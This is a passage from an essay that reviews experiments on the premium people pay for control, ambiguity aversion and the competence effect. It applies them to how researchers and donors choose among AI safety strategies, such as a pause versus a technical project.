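Both experiments rely on what people say about their own chances. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2020) argues that people who want control have a reason to exaggerate those chances, and that much apparent overconfidence is deliberate.

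Owens and colleagues used a common method of paying people for accurate estimates. A person states their chance of succeeding at a task, *p*, and a computer draws a random number, *x*, between 0 and 1. When *x* is no higher than *p*, the person wins a prize if they succeed at the task. When *x* is higher, they get a lottery ticket that wins the same prize with probability *x*.

People who care only about the prize should tell the truth. Suppose someone believes their chance is 60% but says 70%. This matters only when *x* falls between 0.6 and 0.7, because they then have a 60% chance of winning instead of a ticket that wins 65% of the time on average. That happens in a tenth of cases, so the exaggeration lowers their overall chance of winning by only half a percentage point. But it makes them 10 percentage points more likely to bet on their own performance, so people who enjoy that have good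 reason to exaggerate.

If the person's true belief is *b*, their chance of winning is *pb* + (1 − *p*²)/2. Now suppose that winning through their own performance is worth an extra *c*, measured as a share of the value of the prize. This adds *cpb*, and the total is highest when

*p* = *b*(1 + *c*)

With a *c* of 0.18, someone who believes their chance is 60% does best by saying 71%.

To measure *c*, Benoît and colleagues asked students in Amsterdam and Munich to estimate their chance of scoring in the top half on a logic quiz. For some students, the alternative to betting on the quiz was a random draw, as usual. For the others, it was a bet on how well they had done in an earlier memory test, adjusted to pay off equally often. Because both of these bets were on themselves, exaggerating their chance on the quiz gained them no control.

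The average answer was 64.2% in the first group and 54.5% in the second. Accurate judgments would have averaged 50%, so the first group looked overconfident by 14.2 points. A sincere belief about a quiz should not depend on what the other bet is, so the 9.7-point difference between the groups came from exaggeration, which therefore accounts for at least 68% of the first group's apparent overconfidence. The value of 0.18 reflects the first group's answers being 18% higher than the second group's. The second set of rules was more complicated, but everyone had to answer five questions about the payments correctly before continuing.

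In another experiment, some students could bet only on finishing in the bottom half. The results suggest that people dislike winning money for doing badly about as much as they like winning it for doing well. They may therefore value succeeding through their own ability, and not merely having the result depend on them.

This affects how to read the quiz experiment. Suppose a student has a *c* of 0.18 and believes that their own chance is 50% and their partner's is 55%. The student will state their own chance as 59% and then bet on themselves. An experimenter would see an overconfident person who wants as much money as possible, but the student is giving up 5 points for control. Benoît and colleagues therefore think Owens and colleagues underestimated the premium. However, when they tried the method on some of the same puzzles, it raised students' estimates by only 3 points. The students did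 this at the end of a longer session and may have been tired.

People who apply for funding in AI safety are in a similar position, because the odds they state help to decide whether they get to run their own project. A researcher who says that a year of work will add 0.10 points, when the evidence supports 0.05, may not be mistaken about the evidence at all. Showing them better evidence would then do little to change the figure. (Applicants also want the money, of course, which is a simpler reason to exaggerate.)

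### What people pay to avoid

In the experiments so far, keeping control meant not relying on a partner or an algorithm. Korting (2019), in *Taking a Load Off*, found a premium even when nobody else would take over the decision. Participants searched for words in a grid, earned $1 for each one they found, and could pay to have 60 seconds instead of 30. They then considered gambles in which they might lose the chance to buy the extra time, and named the highest fixed fee they would accept to avoid each gamble. For someone who is neutral about both control and risk, that fee is

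(1 − chance of losing the option) × price of the extra time + chance of losing the option × value of the extra time

If the extra time costs 50 cents and is worth $2 to someone, and they have a 10% chance of losing the option, they should be willing to pay a fee of 65 cents. Someone willing to pay 78 cents has a premium of 20%. Korting's participants had an average premium of between 9% and 32%, depending on the gamble and the method of calculation. In dollars, the premium rose almost in proportion to the stakes and to the chance of losing control. If that held at much higher stakes, the premium would not become trivial in important decisions, but Korting tested it only with a few dollars. The reasons participants gave suggest that they overestimated how useful the option would be, so part of the premium may come from that mistake.

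In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) removed any practical benefit of choosing. They first offered each participant a series of choices between two lotteries, adjusting the prize in one until the participant found both equally attractive. They then asked how much the participant would pay to choose between these lotteries instead of letting a stranger choose. Because the participant valued both lotteries equally, it didn't matter which one the stranger picked. This design also deals with ambiguity more convincingly than the quiz experiment did.

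The 1,422 participants would pay 5% of the lottery's expected value on average, but half would pay less than 1%, so the average depends on a minority who would pay much more. About 54% would pay to choose for themselves, at an average of 14%, and 27% would pay to have the stranger choose for them, at an average of 9%. Questionnaires about people's desire for control did not predict who would pay, so asking AI safety researchers how much they like being in charge would probably not identify which of them would give up better odds to keep control.

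When the alternative was a coin toss instead of a stranger, the average premium fell by half. Some people may therefore give up better odds mainly to stop another person from deciding for them.

The premium can also disappear when people give up only part of their control. Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2025), in *Delegating decisions to a lottery can reduce preference for control*, repeated the quiz experiment but asked students at Lancaster University to find the cheapest of four baskets of groceries. Their working paper, *Preference for Control vs. Random Dictatorship* (2024), gives the results in detail. When the alternative was their partner's answer, students bet on themselves 66.2% of the time, although their estimates justified only 53.9%. Another group chose between their own answer and a lottery that was equally likely to use their own answer or their partner's. These students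 bet on themselves 52.3% of the time, slightly less than the 53.6% their estimates justified.

This is surprising, because students had to give up less to keep full control when the alternative was the lottery. Suppose a student has a 50% chance of being right and their partner has a 60% chance. Betting on themselves lowers their chance of winning by 10 percentage points if the alternative is the partner's answer, but by only 5 if it is the lottery, which wins 55% of the time. Someone willing to give up a fixed number of points for full control should therefore insist on it more often when the alternative is the lottery. Estache and colleagues suggest that people like to randomise between their own decision and someone else's, which may make up for the lost control. But the lottery may also have confused the students. Only 30% of those who faced it made choices that fitted a consistent rule,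 compared with 55% of the others.

If the finding holds up, the premium may be smaller in AI safety than most of these experiments imply. People who join a coalition for a pause give up some control but still have a say. Their position is closer to the lottery than to relying entirely on a stranger, although sharing a decision differs from having a random chance of making it alone.

Whether people will hand decisions to AI systems now matters in its own right, partly because some hope to hand much of alignment research to them. In two experiments on hiring and forecasting, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf told participants that an AI agent and a human agent would both outperform them (*Delegating in the Age of AI*, 2025). Participants relied too little on both but were more willing to hand over to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent distrust of AI may mostly be a wish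 to keep deciding. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people in a negotiation preferred an AI that advised them to one that negotiated for them, despite the economic gains from handing over. Some said they liked having full control, but others said they did not trust AI bots. Alignment researchers may have better reasons for such distrust, since nobody can yet assure them that an AI system will do alignment research as well and as honestly as they would.

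### Whose loss it is

Someone who gives up $1.19 so that their own answer counts may be buying something they want. Owens and colleagues point out that people who lose money through false beliefs are clearly worse off, but that this is much less clear for people who knowingly pay for control. Freundt and colleagues cite a long tradition that supports this view. John Stuart Mill called liberty an element of wellbeing, and Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum argue that the freedom to choose matters to a person's quality of life, whatever the person chooses.

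People can be wrong to pay for control even with their own money. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people enjoy choosing because it usually gets them things that suit them better than what others would choose, and teaches them what works. Their experiment offered neither benefit, since the winning shapes were random and participants did not see the results of the choices they kept. Those who paid to choose may have been following a habit that is usually good but was useless here. Freundt and colleagues add that some people might be happiest if nobody had ever offered them the choice. An experiment cannot detect this if it offers everyone the choice.

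None of this justifies keeping control when doing so makes other people less safe. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues write that the usual case for letting people choose for themselves holds only when the interests of third parties are not at stake. In AI safety, the person who keeps control gets all the satisfaction, but everyone exposed shares the added risk, and nearly all of them had no say in the decision.

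Even a small premium can lead to a large loss. Neither a 15% premium nor the 44% premium in the shapes experiment would lead anyone to choose the technical project's 0.05 points over the pause's 0.08, which is 60% more. But if the pause would add only 0.055 points, someone with a 15% premium would choose the technical project and give up 0.005 points, or a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the expected loss is 400,000 lives. These figures are invented, but one person's enjoyment of their work could outweigh a real chance of preventing such a catastrophe only if that chance were extremely small.

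Control can also be useful, since people often work harder on their own projects, learn more from them and can change course when something goes wrong. If these benefits raise the technical project from 0.05 points to 0.06, it becomes the better choice, and the person who chooses it is not giving up better odds to keep control.

Donors have a better defence, because they could have kept the money. Suppose a donor gives $100 to a project they control, although $90 would have done as much good elsewhere. The result is no worse than if they had given $90 elsewhere and spent $10 on dinner. But the donor should recognise that $10 of the gift was for their own enjoyment, and someone who wants to reduce the risk as much as possible would not spend it that way. Grantmakers who manage other people's money and officials who act for the public cannot use this defence.

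It is less clear whether people give up better odds to keep control when this harms others. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an experiment by Fehr, Herz and Wilkening in which people in charge kept their authority even when this was worse for both them and their subordinates. But Bartling, Fehr and Herz found that the premium people put on control shrank as the interests of the two sides diverged. Korting thinks this was partly because people did not want to impose a bad outcome on someone else. People who work on AI safety may feel a similar responsibility. This could make them less willing to give up better odds for control, but it could also lead some of them to leave hard decisions to others who would decide less well.

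## Avoiding unknown odds

Unclear odds can lead people to reject the better option even if they have no wish for control. One researcher in the earlier example chose the technical project, which would reliably add 0.05 points, over a year on the pause, which might add anything from 0 to 0.16 points, with an average of 0.08. This is ambiguity aversion, a preference for a bet with known odds over a comparable bet with unknown odds. Economists use the word "risk" only when people know the odds.

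### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known case began as a thought experiment in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player draws one ball and wins $100 if it matches their bet. They first choose between betting on red and on black. Then, with the same urn, they choose between betting on "red or yellow" and on "black or yellow".

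Most people choose red the first time and "black or yellow" the second. These bets have known odds of 30 in 90 and 60 in 90, respectively. The other two bets have unknown odds because the urn could hold anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls.

Each choice looks sensible, but no set of probabilities fits both. The chance of drawing red is 1/3. Let *b* be the chance of drawing black and *y* the chance of yellow. Someone who prefers red to black, and wants the best chance of winning, must think *b* is less than 1/3. Someone who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" must think *b* + *y* is greater than 1/3 + *y*, so *b* is greater than 1/3. Dislike of risk cannot explain the contradiction, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

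The choices conflict with subjective expected utility, Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice. Under this theory, a person gives every event a single probability, even if it is only a personal judgement, and picks the option with the highest average value. Ellsberg thought many reasonable people break this rule deliberately and in an orderly way.

### Two models of the choice

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin expected utility*, let a person hold a whole set of plausible probabilities instead of a single one. The person works out how good each option would be under the probabilities that are worst for it, then picks the option with the best of these worst cases:

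value of an option = lowest expected utility under any plausible set of probabilities

Suppose a player thinks that Ellsberg's urn holds between 20 and 40 black balls, and judges each bet by its worst case. A bet on red wins 33% of the time. A bet on black wins only 22% of the time if there are 20 black balls, so the player picks red. A bet on "black or yellow" wins 67% of the time however many balls are black. A bet on "red or yellow" wins only 56% of the time if there are 40 black balls and 20 yellow ones, so the player picks "black or yellow". No single set of probabilities matches both choices, because the player assumes 20 black balls when assessing one bet and 40 when assessing another.

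A researcher who follows this rule treats a year of work on the pause as adding nothing, so they would choose the technical project even if it added only 0.001 points.

The model that Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, propose is less extreme. A person prefers option *f* to option *g*, or is indifferent, when

E<sub>μ</sub> φ(E<sub>π</sub> *u*(*f*)) ≥ E<sub>μ</sub> φ(E<sub>π</sub> *u*(*g*))

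Here π is one possible set of odds, and *u* measures how good each outcome is. The person works out an option's expected utility under each π, puts each answer through the function φ, and averages the results, weighting each by μ, how likely they think that π is. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens out as its input rises, bad cases lower the average more than good ones raise it, and the person is ambiguity averse. If φ gets steeper, the person seeks ambiguity.

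Suppose the researcher thinks a year on the pause will add either 0 or 0.16 points, with equal probability, and that φ is the square root. The two roots are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2, and 0.2 squared is 0.04. The researcher therefore values the year the same as a known gain of 0.04 points. They would choose the technical project, which adds 0.05, over the pause, but would choose the pause over a project that added 0.03.

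Klibanoff and colleagues say their model separates a person's beliefs about the odds from the person's attitude to not knowing them. If it does, better research on a pause could narrow the range of plausible effects without making anyone more comfortable with the remaining uncertainty. Epstein (2010), in *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, disputes the separation with three Ellsberg-style thought experiments.

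People may also suspect that none of the sets of odds they have considered is correct, which seems likely with a technology as new as superintelligence. In *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, Aydogan, Berger and colleagues (2022) measured attitudes to this possibility separately in three groups of people, and found that people treat it differently from both known odds and doubt about which of several models is right.

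### When unknown odds attract

Most experiments on ambiguity have copied Ellsberg's examples, in which the player has a fairly good chance of winning something. Researchers who varied the odds and the stakes have often found a different pattern. In the studies reviewed in *Ambiguity attitudes* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015), people tend to avoid ambiguity when they face a likely gain or an unlikely loss, and to seek it when they face an unlikely gain or a likely loss. *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses* (Baillon and Bleichrodt, 2015) found the same fourfold pattern in bets on stock indices.

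Few studies had tested all four cases with one method. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, did so in an experiment with 501 participants, which they published in 2018 under the milder title *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*. Each participant first picked a personal colour. They then chose between a bag with known contents and a bag of 100 chips whose colours nobody in the room knew. With two possible colours, a participant had no reason to put the chance of drawing their own at anything but 50%. With ten colours, the figure was 10%. Some participants stood to win €20, and others could lose €20 that the experimenters had given them. (A further group faced bets that could go either way, and showed no consistent pattern.)

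| Bet | Chose the unknown bag, everyone | Chose the unknown bag, without people close to indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 39% | 15% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 58% | 71% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 48% | 65% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63% | 28% |

The last column matches the fourfold pattern, but it includes only 17 to 26 people per row. Some 63% to 78% of participants were close to indifferent about whether they knew the odds. The evidence on unlikely losses is especially weak because the two columns show opposite preferences. For unlikely gains, both columns show a preference for the unknown bag.

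This could matter a great deal in AI safety, because many plans are long shots with unclear odds. If the pattern carries over, such plans may attract people instead of repelling them. Kocher and colleagues also asked which known chance of winning participants considered as good as the unknown bag. Among those who were clearly not indifferent, the median answer was 43% when the unknown bag offered a 50% chance, and 15% when it offered 10%. A straight line through these two points gives

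equally attractive known odds = 8% + 0.7 × unclear odds

By this rule, a plan with an unclear 20% chance of success looks as good as one with a known 22% chance, and an unclear 5% chance looks as good as a known 11.5%. Someone who judged strategies by their overall odds would then overrate those least likely to succeed, perhaps including human enhancement. The line is only a rough illustration, since the experiment tested nothing below 10%. The marginal effects in the earlier example are below one in a thousand, and people may react quite differently to chances that small.

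The largest study, *Off the Charts* (l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues, 2018), did not find the reversal. It tested 2,939 students in 30 countries with two urns of eight numbered balls. One urn held the numbers 1 to 8, and the other could have some numbers missing and others repeated. Students chose between bets on each urn and various sums of money, which showed how much they valued each bet. For gains, students in every country were ambiguity averse on average. Across the whole sample, they valued the unknown urn as if it lowered their chance of winning by about 8 percentage points. For losses, the average was about 3 points.

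The aversion to ambiguous gains shrank as the odds fell. In one of l'Haridon and colleagues' fitted models, it amounts to about 14 points when the chance of winning is seven in eight, and about 3 points when the chance is one in eight. It did not turn into attraction, which they suggest is because students valued the two urns in separate parts of the experiment, and attitudes to ambiguity are strongest when people compare known and unknown odds directly. They also cite a study in which people began to seek ambiguity at low odds only once the stakes doubled. In the two experiments, then, unclear odds put people off less when success was unlikely, but it is uncertain whether such odds attract them.

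The fourfold pattern does not give a single prediction for AI safety, because the same choice can look like a gain or a loss. A researcher who focuses on a project's small chance of success sees an unlikely gain, so the pattern predicts that they will be drawn to unclear odds. A donor who focuses on catastrophe and puts its chance at 10% sees an unlikely loss and should avoid unclear odds, while a donor who considers catastrophe likely should seek them out. Knowing the donors' backgrounds would not help much, since the best model l'Haridon and colleagues could build from personal characteristics explained only 3% of the variation between individuals.

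Urns may also exaggerate the whole effect. *The Rich Domain of Ambiguity Explored* reports that people are closer to neutral about natural uncertainties than about artificial urns. Experience matters too. Ert and Trautmann, in *Sampling Experience Reverses Preferences for Ambiguity*, let people try out an ambiguous option before choosing, and this reversed the usual preference for known odds. Changes in what people believed about the odds explained only part of the reversal. Technical researchers can run small experiments before committing themselves to a project, whereas nobody can sample a few international treaties first. If the finding applies, unclear odds would put people off a pause more than they put people off technical work. (Feeling knowledgeable about a subject can also make people more willing to accept unclear odds in it.)

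### Negotiators and actuaries

Students playing for a few euros may be a poor guide to the people who would decide on a pause. Berger and Bosetti tested a closer match, climate negotiators, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* They interviewed 80 participants from 49 countries at the Paris climate conference in December 2015. Of these, 43 were negotiators, and most of the others came from campaign groups, universities or business.

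Participants could win €50 by guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, and one in 50 played for real money. One urn held 50 red and 50 black balls, while another held 100 balls in an unknown mix. Of the participants, 57.5% chose the known urn, 27.5% were indifferent and 15% preferred the unknown one. A comparison group of 189 students was more averse to unknown odds, with 70.4% choosing the known urn.

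A third urn put the policymakers in a position like that of a minister whose scientific advisers disagree. One expert said all its balls were red, the other said all were black, and both had excellent records. About 51% of the policymakers (41 people) preferred the urn with the known mix to this one, and 34 of those 41 also avoided the urn with the unknown mix. Officials who dislike unknown odds may therefore be uncomfortable with any AI strategy on which experts strongly disagree, although this experiment cannot show which strategy they would choose instead.

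To test whether people avoid unknown odds only because they find the arithmetic hard, Berger and Bosetti included an urn whose contents depended on a coin toss. It held either 100 red balls or 100 black ones, so the chance of winning was still 50%. Of the 58 policymakers who were not indifferent to ambiguity, 24 correctly treated this urn as equivalent to the simple one. Difficulty with arithmetic could still explain the choices of some of the other 34.

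Actuaries provide a harder test, because they calculate complicated odds for a living. *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, by Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, compared 84 actuaries recruited at a 2018 congress in Berlin with 125 students. In one bet with known but complicated odds, a deck was equally likely to contain 25% or 75% red cards, which makes the overall chance 50%. Students valued this bet 13.6% below one with simple known odds, and actuaries only 2.3% below, so training had almost removed the problem with complicated odds. But both groups valued a bet with unknown odds about 19% below the simple one.

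Both studies of professionals used bets that offered an even chance of a private gain, the kind of bet for which aversion to unknown odds is most common. Neither study shows how negotiators or actuaries would react to a small chance of a gain, or how they would choose on behalf of a whole country.

### Is it a mistake?

In *Risk Experts Are Just As Afraid of the Unknown As Everyone Else*, Bosetti takes the result with the actuaries to suggest that ambiguity aversion is more like a preference than a miscalculation. This does not settle whether the preference is reasonable, because people can calculate correctly and still choose badly.

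Avoiding unknown odds may not be a pure preference either. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, point out that somebody else usually knows the odds in these experiments, so a player might sensibly be wary of betting against a person who has seen inside the urn. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kocher and colleagues hid the contents of the unknown bag even from the experimenters, and 61% of participants still chose the known bag when the gain was likely. In AI safety, nobody knows the true odds of a pause or of a technical plan, though companies know more than outsiders about their own systems.

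Critics argue that ambiguity aversion leads to behaviour nobody would defend. Berger and Bosetti cite Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who object that it can make people avoid information. Suppose a player drawing from Ellsberg's urn will win if the ball is yellow and must also bet on either red or black. Choosing in advance, the player adds black, because "black or yellow" has known odds. Now someone offers to reveal whether the ball is yellow before the player chooses. If it is yellow, the player has won. If it isn't, the player picks red over black. Accepting the information therefore leaves the player with "red or yellow", the bet they wanted to avoid. A player who foresees this would refuse the information, even though it is free and relevant. A funder who reasoned the same way might turn down a free study of whether a pause could work.

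A player can also remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to decide between betting on black and betting on yellow. This gives exactly a one in three chance of winning, whatever the mix of black and yellow balls, which is as good as betting on red. The coin toss works because each black ball fewer means one yellow ball more, but AI safety has no strategy that is certain to succeed exactly when a pause fails.

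Defenders reply that stating a single probability can imply more knowledge than anyone has. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys theories for people whose beliefs do not fit one set of probabilities. As Berger and Bosetti describe this side of the argument, people who avoid ambiguity may be able to think in probabilities but recognise that expected utility theory requires information they lack. Defenders also distinguish two standards of rationality. A choice is objectively rational if the person can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the person that it is wrong. Ellsberg's players can be subjectively rational without being objectively rational.

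This defence depends on where the numbers come from. If a funder knows that half of similar campaigns added 0.16 points and half added nothing, then 0.08 is a sound average, and anyone who wants to reduce the risk as much as possible would be mistaken to reject the pause for a technical project that adds 0.05. If 0.08 is merely the middle of a range somebody made up, the evidence does not show that the pause has the larger marginal effect, so someone who chooses the technical project is not clearly biased. But the evidence does not justify treating the pause as worthless either, since the bottom of the range is no better supported than the middle.

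In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2023) argues that dislike of either risk or ambiguity can give donors a good reason to divide their money among several organisations instead of giving it all to the most promising one. These attitudes also affect whether a donor should prefer a small, certain good to a large one with a small or unknown probability. On this view, two donors could agree on all the evidence about AI safety and reasonably support different strategies.

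### The outcome or one's own contribution

Donors may reasonably dislike ambiguity, but they still have to ask whether they want to limit their uncertainty about how AI turns out or about how much difference they personally make. These aims can lead to opposite choices.

Suppose alignment is either easy or hard. If it is easy, the chance of a good outcome without the researcher is 80%, and a year on the pause adds nothing. If it is hard, the chance is 20%, and a year on the pause adds 0.16 percentage points. A year on the technical project adds 0.05 points in either case. The researcher has no idea how likely each case is and follows the maxmin rule.

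| | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome after a year on the pause | 80.00% | 20.16% | 20.16% |
| Chance of a good outcome after a year on the technical project | 80.05% | 20.05% | 20.05% |
| Points added by a year on the pause | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Points added by a year on the technical project | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A researcher who judges the options by the worst outcome for the world chooses the pause, because it helps most when alignment is hard and the outlook is worst. One who judges them by the worst case for their own contribution chooses the technical project. If the pause instead worked only when alignment was easy, both would choose the technical project.

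The smooth model gives a similar result. The researcher who valued the pause at only 0.04 points applied the square root to their own contribution. If they instead apply it to the total chance of a good outcome, and that chance is 50% without them, a year on the pause is worth as much as a dependable 0.07997 points. One person's work changes the total so little that the curve is almost straight across the change, and the aversion to ambiguity nearly disappears. A strong dislike of ambiguity about the world's future therefore gives an individual very little reason to avoid an uncertain project, unless the project's success is linked to how well things are going anyway.

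KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025) describes a climate model with a similar split. Aversion to ambiguity about how strongly the climate responds to emissions, or how much damage warming does, leads to larger cuts in emissions, but aversion to ambiguity about the cost of those cuts leads to smaller ones. By analogy, uncertainty about the danger from AI is a reason to do more about it, while uncertainty about the remedies is a reason to do less.

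People may respond to unknown odds less strongly than the theory implies. In *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues had 1,500 people in Spain play a game in which a group succeeded only if its members contributed enough in total. A maxmin model predicted that people would contribute more when the chance of success and the effort required were ambiguous, but on average ambiguity made no difference. However, participants were deciding how much to give to one project, not choosing among several.

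Uncertainty about their own contribution may still put off some donors. *Hedging Ambiguity with Pro-Social Preferences* (Heal and Lucchetta, 2026) models investors who accept unclear financial returns because the social benefits are clearer. Donors to AI safety lack this reassurance because the social benefit of their donations is itself unclear.

Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas (2024), in *On the Desire to Make a Difference*, argue that wanting to make a difference can conflict with wanting the world to be better when people are risk averse about their own contribution. Suppose a coin toss will leave ten survivors on heads and none on tails, and an intervention would change this to one survivor on heads and eleven on tails. The intervention is better for the world, since it gives even odds of eleven survivors or one, instead of ten or none. But it also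 has a 50% chance of causing nine more deaths, and someone might refuse to intervene for that reason.

Greaves and colleagues also argue that such preferences can work against a whole group's aims. Suppose 100 people each choose between a project that is sure to add 0.05 points and one that has a 50% chance of adding 0.16 points and otherwise adds nothing. The risky projects succeed or fail independently, and their effects add up. If everyone chooses the safe project, the group adds 5 points. If everyone chooses the risky one, the group adds 8 points on average and has a better than 99.9% chance of adding more than 5, though about half of its members would achieve nothing themselves. Ambiguity is harder to reduce by spreading it across many projects, because a hundred campaigns for the same treaty could all fail for the same unforeseen reason.

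## Preferring bets on one's own expertise

People often prefer to bet on their own judgement, even though they can only guess how likely they are to be right. Ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, should make them avoid such bets. In an experiment that William Howell published in 1971, players won only if they hit a target with a dart and a roulette wheel then stopped on a marked section. Howell varied the difficulty of the two parts while keeping the overall chance of winning the same. In 87% of their choices, players left more to the dart, although ambiguity aversion should have led them to leave as much as possible to the wheel, since they knew its odds but not their own.

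Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, report Howell's result and propose the competence effect to explain it. They argue that people like betting on their own judgement in subjects where they feel knowledgeable, even when the odds are unclear, but prefer a lottery where they feel ignorant.

### Bets at matched odds

Heath and Tversky first tested this on 55 students, who answered 30 multiple-choice questions, with four options each, on subjects such as history and sport. The students stated how confident they were in each answer, then chose between betting on it and betting on a lottery whose chance of winning matched their stated confidence. Someone who was 75% sure, for example, could bet on being right or draw from a bag of 100 chips, 75 of which would win.

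Students who played for money bet on their own answer 29% of the time when they were at most 50% sure, and 55% of the time when they were at least 75% sure. Among students who played for course credit, the figures were 22% and 69%. When Heath and Tversky repeated the experiment with slightly different lotteries, students who were 75% sure bet on their own answer 70% of the time, even though the lottery had a 6% higher chance of winning.

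Kocher and colleagues found the opposite with bags of coloured chips, where unclear odds made likely gains less attractive and unlikely gains more attractive. Heath and Tversky explain the difference by arguing that people with low confidence in a guess usually know little about the subject. To separate confidence from knowledge, they asked 108 students to predict events such as which film would win the Oscar for best picture. When students thought their guess was more likely wrong than right, they preferred it to a matched lottery 61% of the time in subjects they felt they knew well, but only 36% of the time in other subjects.

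The best-known result comes from a smaller experiment. Heath and Tversky asked 110 students to rate their knowledge of football and politics, and recruited 23 who felt strong in one and weak in the other. These students predicted the results of 20 football games and of the 1988 presidential election in various states. They then ranked sets of three bets with the same stated chance of winning: one on their strong subject, one on their weak subject and one on a lottery. With 1 as the best rank, the average was 1.64 for the strong subject, 2.12 for the lottery and 2.23 for the weak subject.

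Always betting on the lottery would have won 69% of the time, and always betting on the strong subject only 60%. Heath and Tversky describe this as a loss of 15% of expected earnings, although nine points out of 69 is closer to 13%. The whole loss came from overconfidence. The lottery's odds matched the students' stated confidence, so students who judged their own odds correctly would have lost nothing by preferring their strong subject. But they overrated their chances more in their strong subject, where they most wanted to bet, than in their weak one. In the weak subject, they were right 64% of the time.

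People will also pay more for bets on familiar subjects when nobody asks them to state any odds. In another experiment, 68 students put a cash value on various bets that paid $15 if they won. Some valued a bet that the distance from New York to San Francisco was more than 2,500 miles, and others valued a bet that it was less. One of the two bets must win, so their average value should be $7.50. The same applies to bets on the distance from Beijing to Bangkok, which Heath and Tversky assumed the students knew less about. Across 12 such comparisons, the familiar bets averaged $7.12 and the unfamiliar ones $5.96, a premium of nearly 20%.

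The students valued a coin toss for the same prize at $7, so most of that premium reflects reluctance to bet on unfamiliar subjects. In the football and politics experiment, though, most of the difference came from attraction to the strong subject. So it is unclear whether specialists would mainly overvalue their own field or undervalue others, but either bias would push them toward their own field.

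### Credit and blame

Heath and Tversky think that people consider credit and blame as well as money when they bet. A football expert can attribute a correct prediction to knowledge and a wrong one to an upset. For someone who knows nothing about football, a correct prediction looks like luck and a wrong one like ignorance. A lottery falls between the two, since nobody earns much credit or blame for a random draw.

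This account predicts that people will avoid bets on facts they could have known but don't. Heath and Tversky offered 184 people a choice between two bets, each paying $5 for a correct guess. One was on whether a randomly chosen share would rise or fall the next day, and the other was on whether it had risen or fallen the day before. The odds are equally unclear, but 67% preferred to bet on the next day's movement. People also preferred a lottery to betting that their own answer was wrong. Winning that bet would bring little credit, and Benoît and colleagues found that people dislike earning money by doing badly.

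An alignment researcher could face the same incentives. Colleagues may see a failed experiment as a reasonable attempt at a hard problem, but a failed effort to influence a treaty as naive. A researcher who cares about their reputation might then avoid political work even if they thought it was as likely to succeed as their research.

### Whether the person needs the skill

The psychologist Adam Goodie has proposed a different explanation, the control account, in which people are drawn to tasks that reward skill whether or not they have that skill themselves. A task offers control in this sense if people could learn to do better at it. If the competence account is right, someone who is bad at geography will avoid betting on their answers to geography questions. The control account predicts that they will still prefer those bets to a lottery, because they could learn geography.

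Goodie and Young (2007), in *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty*, tested the control account with bets that were fair if people judged their own confidence correctly. Students compared the populations of two US states or cities and said how sure they were of each answer. They could then turn down a bet on that answer or accept it. In one version, a correct answer won 100 points and a wrong one cost

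points lost = 100 × confidence ÷ (1 − confidence)

A student who was 75% sure would therefore win 100 points or lose 300. If such answers are right 75% of the time, the bet is worth 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 300 = 0 points on average, the same as not betting. If they are right only 70% of the time, the bet loses 20 points on average. In the other version, students could take a certain 100 points or make a bet that gave them 100 ÷ confidence if they were right (133 points at 75% confidence) and nothing if they were wrong.

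Half the students bet on their answers. The others bet on what looked like a random draw. If a student had been 75% confident in an answer, the computer said it would choose a number between 0 and 100, and the student would win if it was 75 or lower. In fact, the student won if their earlier answer had been right. The supposedly random bets therefore had the same stakes as bets on the answers, with wins and losses in the same order.

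Students accepted 75.8% of the bets on their answers and 55.5% of the bets that seemed random. The difference appeared at every level of confidence. The students played for points and course credit rather than money, so they may have accepted bets more freely. That applies to both groups, but it could have widened the gap if betting on knowledge is more fun. Goodie and Young report similar results from a separate experiment that used money.

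Control in Goodie's sense differs from perceived controllability. The students had already given their answers, so they could no longer affect whether they won. They seem to have liked the bets because the task rewarded skill, and they need not have believed they could still influence the result.

Goodie's earlier experiments, published in 2003, mixed questions from many subjects and found a different pattern. People betting on their knowledge accepted fewer bets than those facing apparently random bets when their confidence was low, and more when it was high. According to the University of Georgia Research Magazine, people were keenest to bet when they felt most confident, even if their odds were least favourable, which Goodie calls "paradoxical betting". Under the formula, someone who is 95% sure stands to lose 1,900 points to win 100. If they are right only 85% of the time, they lose 200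 points per bet on average.

Goodie and Young's second experiment tested whether competence affects willingness to bet. Five groups answered different kinds of geography questions, with average accuracy ranging from about 70% to 85%. The groups that knew more accepted more bets, as the competence account predicts, but they were also more confident. For answers given with the same confidence, the groups accepted bets at nearly the same rate. Among individual students, the more accurate ones were slightly more willing to bet in one version but not in the other.

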